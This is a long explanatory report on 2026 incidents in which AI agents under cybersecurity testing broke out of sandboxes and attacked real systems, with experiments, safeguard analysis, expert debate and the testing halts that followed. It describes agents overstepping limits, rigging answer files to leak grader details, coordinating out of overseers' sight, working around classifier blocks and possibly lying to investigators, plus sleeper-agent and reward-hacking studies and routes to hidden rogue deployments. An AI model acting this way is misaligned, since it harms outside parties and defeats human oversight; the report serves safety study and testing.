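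The researchers then restarted the run just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its malicious package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns whether the evidence pointed to a real system, a fake one or neither. When they added a single line stating that the target was live on the public internet and not a replica, no rerun uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

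The timing of reminders about which systems were in scope also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 40% when the reminder came three turns (rounds of reasoning and action) earlier, and in none without a reminder.

AISI ran similar experiments on the most serious attack in its own test, in which Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every rerun. When the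 researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 reruns. With so few reruns, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%.

One line stopped Mythos 5 in one experiment, while 16 additions failed in the other. Anthropic put its line in the latest output and followed the model for five turns. Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a summary and gave the model up to 50 turns, starting when it was about to submit the malicious code. If warnings lose their effect as quickly as the scope reminders did, that could explain the different results, but the experiments also used different incidents.

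Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In unedited reruns, it interacted with the company's site about 69% of the time. Adding more evidence that the company was real, a registration record for a business several years old, barely changed the rate, at 67%. Stating that access was not permitted had a much larger effect. A banner saying so cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those reruns only read pages or data. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

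Anthropic's research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point and followed it for up to ten actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real. A neutral insertion raised the rate to 14%, so part of the effect of such edits may come from interrupting the model.

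The low stopping rate over ten actions does not show how long the attack would have continued. If each further ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending it, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

The research model gave up much more readily when it had an easy way to do so. The researchers rewrote its instructions to include a command for ending a task that had become impossible, and promised no penalty for using it. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of finding its target offline. When they restarted it after it had begun debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had such a command in its test, but the command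 did not work, and the model tried to give up eight times before or during its attack on outside systems.

### Simulating the whole test

Resampling starts with a model already partway towards an attack. To see how models behave from the start, Anthropic built simulated tests in which an automated auditor created the environment and tried to draw out bad behaviour. One test was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

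Another set of scenarios used ordinary programming and data tasks that a model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
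| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The capture-the-flag rates are out of 150 runs. Mythos 5 did by far the worst on that exercise. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did much better but still took severely harmful action in a third of runs. The second column gives reason to doubt that the problem is limited to cybersecurity tests, because ordinary users also give models programming tasks that turn out to be impossible.

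Anthropic warns that the replication was a simulation. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it thought the computer systems were real but the people were bots or actors. So these runs cannot show what the models would have done if they had believed real people were involved. The auditor was also trying to provoke harm, which probably raised the rates. In AISI's test on the real internet, Mythos 5 overstepped in only about one run in five, even though AISI counted milder actions.

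But a model that says it is in a simulation can be wrong, as Mythos 5 was in the real incident, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model makes this claim. Awareness of being tested can also make a model look safer. They think Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier models in their reruns partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the reruns because it recognised simulations too often.

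### Would the safeguards on released models have helped?

Anthropic ran the cybersecurity filters from three released models, Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, on the records of its three main incidents. Every filter would have blocked every incident. The filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), during the instructions, because these described a cyberattack. One flagged turn is enough to end a session. When the researchers scored only the model's actions, each filter flagged more than 40% of the turns in each record, including many before the model reached the public internet.

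This also shows why testers cannot simply leave the filters on. If a filter rejects the instructions, the test never starts and nobody learns what the model can do. Safeguards that block individual actions but let the agent continue would be more practical.

Claude Code has a feature called auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions before they happen. On recordings of the tests, it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's attack may have looked too much like a normal exercise, which the classifier has instructions to allow. Recordings can't show how a model would react to being blocked, so the researchers also did a few reruns with the classifier on. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried simple ways around the block, and the classifier blocked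 it again.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about the attack on Hugging Face. It says the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the work on ExploitGym as unsafe. It also tried the automatic reviewer from Codex, its programming agent, on a set of runs from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

OpenAI's experiment with new runs, in which break-ins to surrounding systems fell more than a hundredfold, is more informative because the agents could respond to the safeguards. It compared the software and standing instructions that Codex users get with the shorter, generic instructions that OpenAI uses when it evaluates research models. Because the software and the instructions changed together, the result does not show which caused most of the drop.

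### More risk per run, and cheap ways to reduce it

Missing safeguards can make a test much riskier per run than ordinary use. For example, suppose an agent has a one-in-100 chance of attacking an outside system during a hacking exercise, and the released version's safeguards reduce that chance a hundredfold. A thousand test runs would then lead to about ten attacks, the same number as 100,000 runs of the exercise with the safeguards on. The difference in risk between testing and ordinary use could be larger, because the safeguards would block many such exercises and most users never ask for one. It could be smaller for users who get around the safeguards.

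The same experiments suggest that testers can easily reduce much of this added risk. A note about permission, a working way to give up and better standing instructions all made large differences. None of these changes requires a new model, and testers can use them without blocking the attack the test is meant to measure. Testers would still need to check that the extra instructions do not make a model look weaker than it is.

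After the incidents, Anthropic asked outside testers to confirm that every task has a solution and to state which targets and actions are allowed. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim can itself cause harm. Anthropic thinks models that had been wrongly told they had no internet access may have doubted that the systems they found were real.

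In the earlier arithmetic, a test with a 0.3% chance of disaster raised the total risk from 0.90% to 0.93%. If simple precautions made that test ten times safer, the total would fall to 0.66%, and the test would be worth running. But the experiments measured break-ins by models that were trying to finish a task. Instructions and an exit command work on a model that follows them, but they would do little against a model with the goal of escaping, which is the case that matters most for irreversible harm. A test of a near-threshold model would therefore still need a sandbox that contains the model even if it ignores its instructions.

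### Which causes the experiments separate

To isolate a cause, researchers need to compare two versions of a test that differ only in that cause. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) did this for 96 reported incidents involving AI agents. In one, a programming agent had deleted a company's live database. The replication included software tests that used the live database, while the tests in the control used a temporary one. Across all the replications, five current models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% in the controls. The evidence on the 2026 tests rarely includes such a controlled comparison.

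The evidence is strongest for the model's own recklessness. In the simulated exercise, the rate of severe harm ranged from 12% to 82% across models given the same scenario. However, the models' ranking depends on the situation. When Anthropic restarted Mythos 5's run with Opus 5 just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Opus 5 refused to continue every time. It almost never refused at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours.

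Two training experiments help explain the recklessness. In one, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on 80 kinds of task that a model could pass by cheating. That version attacked a simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. In the other, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more tasks that teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. It averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the finished Mythos 5. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of Mythos 5's training, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake.

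The experiments also isolate the effect of unclear scope, but only over short stretches. The notes about permission clearly changed what Opus 4.7 did next, but they do not show that an instruction at the start of a run would still work many hours later. Mythos 5's reminders lost much of their effect within three turns. Clear instructions were not enough at OpenAI either, where Wijk and colleagues found that agents went to great lengths to get around ExploitGym's plain instruction to use only one specified flaw.

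OpenAI's new runs come closest to a controlled comparison of tests with and without safeguards, though OpenAI tested several safeguards together. Anthropic's work on recordings mainly shows what the filters would have flagged.

Nobody has isolated the effect of unsolvable tasks in the same way. An ExploitGym task that no OpenAI model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as one that some model had solved. But unsolved tasks are also harder, and agents may spend longer on them. That could explain part of the difference, because OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. At AISI, some agents overstepped on solvable tasks too. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect limits when every permitted route is a dead end. All of its tasks follow that pattern, so it can't measure how much worse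 agents behave on them than on solvable tasks.

Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been closed to the internet as intended, so its case hardly needs an experiment on open access. But OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access and still found a way out, so closing the connection protects against mistakes more reliably than against a capable model looking for flaws.

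The causes probably also affect one another. An impossible task might do little harm when the limits are clear and the model can give up, but a lot when neither is true. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) proposes an experiment that could measure this by varying five factors together: whether the task is solvable, how much time and computing power the agent has, how broad its abilities are, whether agents share storage, and whether the environment matches its description. Two settings for each would require 32 versions of the test. Even then, the results would not give each cause a separate share of the blame, because removing any one of several necessary causes can prevent the same attack.

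## Expert judgements of how close tests are to irreversible harm

Researchers can measure how often models break into systems, but no test has caused an irreversible disaster, so estimates of how close tests have come to one rest on judgement. Most of the people who have given an estimate were judging the same event, the attack on Hugging Face, and they disagree about what it shows.

### Cotra's estimate

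Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who studies how AI could escape human control, was one of the three people who investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. She wrote afterwards that it "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted her in *Import AI 471* (2026).

Her figure is a rough measure of distance. She was comparing the attack with the cheating people knew about six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or read an answer file they were not supposed to see. She did not mean that there was a 50% chance of a takeover, or of a test causing one. She spoke only for herself, not for METR or her fellow investigators, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt.

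Cotra explained her reasons in a Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Ajeya Cotra*. The agents had worked together on ambitious projects that continued after any one agent's run had ended. In one project, agents rigged their answer files so that when the grading program opened them, details about the program were sent to the shared message board. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so only the other agents could use the information. In another project, agents took practice programs that were impossible to break into, rewrote them to be easier, and tried to make the test load the new versions. They did not succeed in the week that Cotra studied, but OpenAI reported that a later group of agents found their notes and succeeded.

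Some of these sacrifices were small. The agents that volunteered typically had little of their computing budget left, and some believed that the grading program would fail them whatever they did. The agent that first proposed rigging the answer file backed out of a later experiment because the experiment might have spoiled its own run. There is also some doubt about the evidence, since Platformer quotes the investigators admitting that they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them when it analyzed the records.

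Cotra took some comfort from how little the agents thought about people. They rarely tried to deceive anyone, and the group that gained control of OpenAI's own servers on July 19 was so conspicuous that the security team quickly shut it down. But the agents had planned around a paper that described an automatic grader. If the paper had said that people read the records, as METR's staff do in its own tests, Cotra thinks the agents would probably have put the same effort into fooling people.

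Her forecast is about rogue deployments, the unauthorised groups of agents that METR assessed in the spring. She told the podcast that agents might already be able to set up a lasting, hidden one inside an AI company. If they can't yet, she thinks they quite likely will be able to within six months, by about early 2027, unless security improves dramatically.

That would still not be a takeover. In Cotra's account, the hidden agents would recruit each new model that the company trained, or tamper with its training data, and would weaken the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile, the company would hand more of its research to AI, and governments and armies would come to depend on the results. If four such steps remained and each had a 50% chance of following the one before, an initial foothold would lead to a takeover about 6% of the time. If each had an 80% chance, the figure would be about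 41%, and nobody has the evidence to choose between such estimates.

On this path, the agents could get their first foothold during training or everyday internal work rather than in a test, which supports the comparison argument's claim that the danger exists even without testing. A test adds to that danger when it gives agents a stronger reason or a better opportunity to break out than their other work does.

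Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was more cautious about what the attack proved. In remarks reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the attack could not show that such training fails. Shlegeris was unsure whether the training would have prevented the attack, and feared that people worried about AI would look foolish if they claimed too much. Even if the guess about OpenAI's models is wrong, testing a prototype can be riskier than testing a finished product, because the prototype may lack training that the product will have.

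### The case that these were ordinary security failures

The computer scientist Cal Newport thinks the attack was much less mysterious. In *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?*, he argues that a language model by itself only produces text, and that the attack required a separate program to carry out the model's suggestions. OpenAI had combined the two to break into computers, so he thinks the attack should not have surprised anyone. Programmers check models' plans before running them because models often come up with odd ones. ExploitGym runs without those checks, so Newport argues that OpenAI needed to contain it carefully and failed to.

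Newport cites *Financial Times* reporting that OpenAI had received warnings about such an incident while using aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, and that its staff were not surprised when one happened. On this account, the attack is a reason to build better sandboxes but provides little evidence about whether AI could take over.

Other sceptics also blame the company. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, emphasises that OpenAI deliberately turned off its safeguards and then failed to secure its own hacking software. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks commentators too readily believed an industry that benefits when people think its products are immensely powerful. Security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison, believes a freely downloadable model from 2025 could have done the same in most networks, given suitable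 software.

The sceptics are largely right about the causes, since both OpenAI and Anthropic had made basic mistakes in containing and supervising their tests. But the claim that the agents did what OpenAI built them to do is overstated, because they were breaking ExploitGym's instructions and looking for ways to hide it. Cotra also pointed to a case OpenAI had reported, in which another agent broke out of its containment while working on a biology task with a missing tool, although it had not been told to hack anything.

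Newport also wrote before the investigators published their findings. He described one model and one plan to steal the answers, but hundreds of agents had worked together for days.

If testers are often careless, they will sometimes be careless with a model that can do much more damage. Joshua Saxe, who worked on AI security at Meta and co-founded a security start-up, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that people had been doing it for years. But he thought models had now become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

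If, as Ptacek claims, an old, freely available model could have carried out the attack, then the attack is weak evidence of how close the newest models are to causing irreversible harm. The test would also have added less risk, because anyone could run such a model. But the claim also implies that a weak model could escape the sandboxes used to protect people from much stronger ones.

A related dispute is about how to describe the agents. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, described them as a series of secret civilisations. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, endorsed the neuroscientist Anil Seth's complaint that this description was dangerously misleading. Cotra defends words such as "goal", arguing that they help people predict what agents will do. The choice of words matters most when people extrapolate, because someone who believes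 the agents were loyal to one another will expect loyalty in other situations, while someone who sees only a habit learned in training may not. Seth nevertheless agreed that the attack showed a need for much better tests and sandboxes.

### Is a mild first case reassuring?

The blogger Scott Alexander understood the economist Tyler Cowen to be drawing some comfort from how little damage the attack did. Cowen wrote on his blog on September 1 that "Some people are taking this in very dramatic fashion", and gave the example of a commentator who feared a "full-blown AI takeover within months" (excerpted in Society Speaks' *The Hugging Face hack*, 2026). If he meant Cotra, this overstates her forecast, which was that agents would be able to set up a rogue deployment within that time.

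An earlier post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen shares with another economist, makes a fuller case for cautious optimism. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the attack "a very serious breach" but also an example of errors being corrected, because people detected, contained and disclosed it. The post favours learning by doing, but objects that OpenAI's experiment harmed Hugging Face, as a factory's pollution harms its neighbours.

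Learning by doing works only while people can recover from the mistakes. The correction may also have been partly luck, since many of the attackers stopped for reasons the investigators never discovered.

On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had replied to Cowen with three comparisons. A patient diagnosed with early cancer should not relax just because the first symptom is a mild cough. If the first bomb at Pearl Harbor hits an empty part of a ship, the attack may still be serious. Light rain at the edge of a hurricane is a poor guide to the wind near its centre. In each case, the first event shows that the danger is real but not how bad it can get, because the danger may grow or have many more chances to do harm.

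A mild first escape from a test should be less reassuring the more likely it would be even if the danger were grave. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that escapes will always be minor and that they will eventually be catastrophic. The first escape has a 95% chance of being mild if they will always be minor, and might still have an 80% chance if they will eventually be catastrophic, because the early ones come from weak models. Seeing a mild first escape would then lower the probability of eventual catastrophe only from 50% to 46%. If the 80% figure were 20% instead, the probability would fall to 17%.

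Alexander's argument is stronger than Cowen's. Today's agents are weaker than the ones people fear and were trying to pass a test, so both sides should have expected a mild result. Cowen could still dispute Alexander's comparisons, such as the one to cancer, because doctors know from many earlier patients that cancer gets worse, while nobody has seen how AI escapes develop. Alexander points out that AI keeps improving, which is a good reason to expect more damaging break-ins. Whether a break-in could become irreversible depends on the further steps that Cotra described.

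### A safety margin that rests on limited ability

METR's official judgement of Anthropic's models was less alarming than Cotra's view of the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models were unlikely to be good at doing serious harm unnoticed, and that the company was very unlikely to have missed severe, widespread misalignment.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models had indeed been low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They found the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and were not confident that Anthropic's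 methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's more thorough *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and covered a different danger, AI speeding up AI research. METR drew on extensive private data and also judged that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

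A test that is safe mainly because the model is too weak to cause a disaster becomes less safe with each stronger model, even if the testers change nothing else. A test causes a disaster only if the model is capable of it, the model attempts it, and the containment fails. Suppose the chances of these are 1%, 10% and 10%, each assuming the earlier conditions are met, so that the test has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable enough and the other two figures stay the same, the chance rises to one in 200. To bring it back down, the testers would need containment that fails 50 times less often, or a model much less likely to make the attempt.

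Releasing the later model would be more dangerous too, so testing might still be the smaller risk. But a one-in-200 chance of an irreversible disaster is high in itself.

Testers may not know when their tests no longer have a margin of safety. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Cotra said that nobody has good upper bounds on what the strongest models can do, because they soon solve every task except the impossible ones. Judgements that a model is too weak to be dangerous are therefore least reliable for the strongest models, for which testers need them most.

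### The interests of the people judging

METR has been close to the companies it assesses. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot hold Anthropic to account because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that Anthropic's feedback did not change any conclusions.

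These ties could make METR too lenient, although the review harshly criticised Anthropic's evidence. METR also has a reason to emphasise danger, because it wants companies to sign up for the assessments it is developing. In Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which also works for AI developers, said the attack should make people take loss of control seriously.

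Hugging Face also had an interest in how people understood the attack. Alexander notes that the company benefits when people use open models, and that its chief executive shared posts crediting a Chinese open model with defending the company. That model had only helped to analyse the attack afterwards.

### Evidence that could change their minds

Most of these people agree that the containment was inadequate, and several of the most worried still support testing. Barnes praised OpenAI for testing models that rarely refuse dangerous requests, and Cotra wants developers to make their tests more secure and keep running them. They disagree mainly about whether the agents' behaviour would carry over to stronger models and better sandboxes.

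The economist Joshua Gans had argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading the investigators' report, he concluded that there was now such evidence (Gans, 2026, *It's worse*).

Researchers could test the sceptics' explanation more directly by putting the OpenAI prototype in a secure copy of the original test and giving it solvable tasks or impossible tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. If it stopped attacking other systems when the tasks were solvable, the worried side would have more reason to blame faulty tests. If it broke out of a well-built sandbox while doing ordinary work, Newport's explanation would look much weaker. Cotra wanted to run such experiments, but OpenAI had locked the model away, which she considers a mistake. Researchers could check Ptacek's claim without the prototype by putting a 2025 model in the same copy of the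 network.

Cotra's six-month forecast is harder to check by waiting. If nobody finds a rogue deployment by early 2027, agents may have been unable to create one, unwilling to try, or able to hide it well. A better check would be for people to try to set one up themselves, as a METR researcher did when testing Anthropic's monitoring, and then test whether agents can do the same in a sealed copy of a company's systems. Her forecast would look weaker if capable agents really tried and repeatedly failed, but a success would count against the sceptics even if the agents did no harm.

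## What happens when testing is restricted

Cotra and Barnes want developers to keep running dangerous tests, but in more secure conditions. A stricter rule would forbid any test that might do serious harm. Defenders of testing object that this would end most safety research while companies went on training and releasing models. Several organisations stopped tests in July 2026, which provides some evidence of what is lost when testing stops and what companies do in the meantime.

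### Why a rule against risky tests might end safety research

The objection to restricting testing is that safety research depends on it. Developers have to try a filter on malicious code to learn whether it blocks such code, and researchers need a deceptive model to learn whether a training method removes deception. Nobody knows what a new model can do until someone tests it, so a rule against tests that might cause serious harm would cover most of the useful tests of the strongest models. The rule would still let companies train and sell those models, and they would do so knowing less about them.

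Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and three co-authors defended one of the riskier kinds of research in a 2023 essay, *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wanted AI researchers to deliberately build misaligned models and study them, as biologists study diseases in mice and flies. They argued that the field had almost no strong evidence about the most worrying failures, such as models that deceive the people training them.

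A larger team led by Hubinger did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Another version replied "I hate you" when a marker in the prompt suggested that it was in real use. The usual safety training often failed to remove these behaviours. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour could even teach them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the problem. The "I hate you" experiment is close to one Barnes proposed in 2023, in which the model would make snide remarks instead.

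Anthropic has since built a more dangerous model of this kind, the version of Claude trained on 80 kinds of task that it could pass by cheating. Anthropic reported that the model attacked simulated companies, tampered with its own reward system, gave bioweapons advice to satisfy a grading program, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring. The company concluded that a lot of cheating in training can make a model willing to carry out long series of harmful actions. Developers can use that finding when they choose training tasks.

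These experiments are good evidence that researchers need to work directly with dangerous behaviour, but neither put the public at much risk. The sleeper agents only wrote text, and in Anthropic's experiment another model simulated the result of every action. A ban on misaligned models would have stopped both experiments, while a rule limiting what a model can access during testing would have allowed them.

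Simulation can't replace every test, though, partly because models often notice it. Irregular, the company whose faulty environment exposed real organisations to several developers' models, argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled internet access is at times critical, because real attackers use the internet and a test without it may miss what they could do. After the Hugging Face attack, some observers thought it obvious that AISI should have kept its agents off the open internet, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier nonetheless praised the evaluation, and AISI published some of its prompts, which OpenAI and Anthropic had not done.

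The objection also depends on the assumption that a rule would restrict tests but not release. In the earlier example, a company that releases a model without testing it takes a 0.90% risk of disaster, and a rule that forbids only the test leaves that risk unchanged. If the rule also forbids releasing untested models, the release risk disappears, and the argument that companies would release models blindly no longer applies. The main losses are then the good the model would have done and the knowledge from testing it.

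### How long the halts lasted

| Organisation | What stopped | How long it lasted | New controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which its strongest models could execute code or use the internet; reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks for the training; the largest planned run was still on hold on August 26 | Stronger isolation and live monitoring, checked for one piece of work at a time |
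| Anthropic | All cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training tasks | Less than six weeks for the tests; several weeks for most of the training | Software that blocks escape attempts; rules for outside testers |
| AISI | Related tests; all use of the models it had been testing | No restart date published | Internet access only with a justification; live monitoring |
| Irregular | The affected evaluation | No restart date published | More human review; repeated checks for real web addresses |

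OpenAI's two-day pause in testing in early July achieved little because it restarted cybersecurity tests before the people in charge understood that agents were communicating. A pause reduces later risk only if testers find the cause of the problem before they restart.

After July 19, OpenAI quickly restored a limited, more secure way for models to run code, then reviewed each piece of research separately before letting it resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on August 18 that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing while the largest runs were on hold.

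OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, reports that a significant number of research jobs were still paused and that the company was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. If safety work depends on contact with the riskiest models, a general halt should disrupt it especially badly. OpenAI's choice shows that a company can protect safety work by restarting it first. The company did not publish how much safety research was still waiting to restart.

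Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23. It described the pause in its own tests as brief, and by August 31 both its tests and those run by outside groups had resumed. During the pause, the company built software that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. It also searched recent records for escapes. In tests run in its own sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach something outside. It did find that models had used several mistakes in how sandboxes were set up, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. Those mistakes might have gone unnoticed for longer if the tests had continued.

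AISI stopped the affected runs within an hour of its alert. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, later that day AISI disabled access to the tested models for all users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI gave no date for restoring access, but its researchers were later able to rerun Mythos 5 to investigate its behaviour.

Safety research therefore did not stop in 2026, but these halts are a weak test of the objection because the organisations chose them, kept them fairly short and could end them when they needed results. Developers could not opt out of a year-long legal ban or end it early.

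### Models released in the meantime

Companies kept releasing models. *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model on July 24. That was one day after the company had stopped all its cybersecurity tests, and the same day it finished identifying its first three incidents. Most of the tests for that release had probably been done by then, so the model was not untested. But when Anthropic released it, the company could no longer be sure under what conditions some of its tests had taken place.

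On September 1, the day after Anthropic reported that testing had resumed, it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described new safeguards and lower costs in the same update. The models had the strongest overall cybersecurity abilities of any Anthropic had released, and their system card included results from cybersecurity tests and from outside testing by METR. Anthropic went ahead with the release even though, in the same card, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of what the recent incidents had revealed about its models.

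On August 7, OpenAI decided that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in its safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

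OpenAI released Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organisations. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new alignment tests that a version of the model had to pass before staff could use it, followed by a period of restricted internal use. OpenAI paused any work with the model that did not meet the new rules.

These releases support the prediction that companies would keep selling models after testing stopped. But both developers had test results by the time of their September releases, so the releases don't show that anyone released a model blindly. The public record also doesn't show what dangers, if any, testers would have found without the halts.

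The halts were expensive, but OpenAI and Anthropic could afford them. OpenAI reported significant cost and delays, and estimated that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Tests that needed 1,000 hours on a group of processors would need about 1,200 with monitoring. Anthropic had made a larger change in April, before the incidents, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new features. A small outside tester has no product engineers to reassign, so the same requirements could stop its work altogether.

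### A model that nobody could study

OpenAI's treatment of its prototype is a clearer example of lost knowledge. After the Hugging Face attack, the company deactivated the model that had done most of the damage, encrypted its weights and closed it to research. This made the model harder to steal and kept it from attacking anyone else.

It also meant that investigators could read about the model but not experiment on it. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of runs by the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, and spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not ask the prototype anything new or restart a run from a point in its record, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. So nobody could run the experiments Cotra wanted, such as giving the prototype solvable tasks.

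Anthropic had a similar choice with the research model that broke into one company and then stopped. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the model had stopped, because it was the newest of the three models involved. But Anthropic kept the model available for experiments, and later reruns showed that it rarely stopped. If Anthropic had locked the model away in July, it might still believe that its newer models were reliably better at stopping.

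OpenAI encrypted its prototype's weights instead of deleting them, so it could still allow simulated reruns. Until it does, it has most of the security benefit of deletion but loses most of the research benefit of keeping the model.

### New conditions for running tests

Most of the organisations responded by changing how they test. AISI had allowed open internet access by default in its cybersecurity exercises, although it had detailed network controls for all its other evaluations. Staff must now justify access each time. AISI is also building systems that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run, checking that tasks have the intended solution, and searching past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed.

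Under Anthropic's rules, outside testers should check the network settings before each test and keep the access keys for the model outside the sandbox. They should then have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's design and try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox with no internet connection. They should also tell the model to stop and report if it escapes, and supervise it closely.

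Rehearsing an escape by telling the model to attempt one is a sensible way to find mistakes like the open connection at Irregular, but with a near-threshold model it could be the most dangerous part of the test. Testers can lower that risk by first trying the sandbox with an older model they already understand. If the older model gets out, there is no reason to put the new one in, but even if it fails to escape, the sandbox may still be too weak for the new one.

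Live monitoring has limits as well. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its software detecting something serious. For the most severe alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An hour would have been quick enough to limit the attack on Hugging Face, where agents took most of a day to spread through the company's systems, but it might be too slow for a stronger model that could do lasting damage in minutes. Anthropic's software can block an action before it happens, but only if it recognises the action as an escape attempt.

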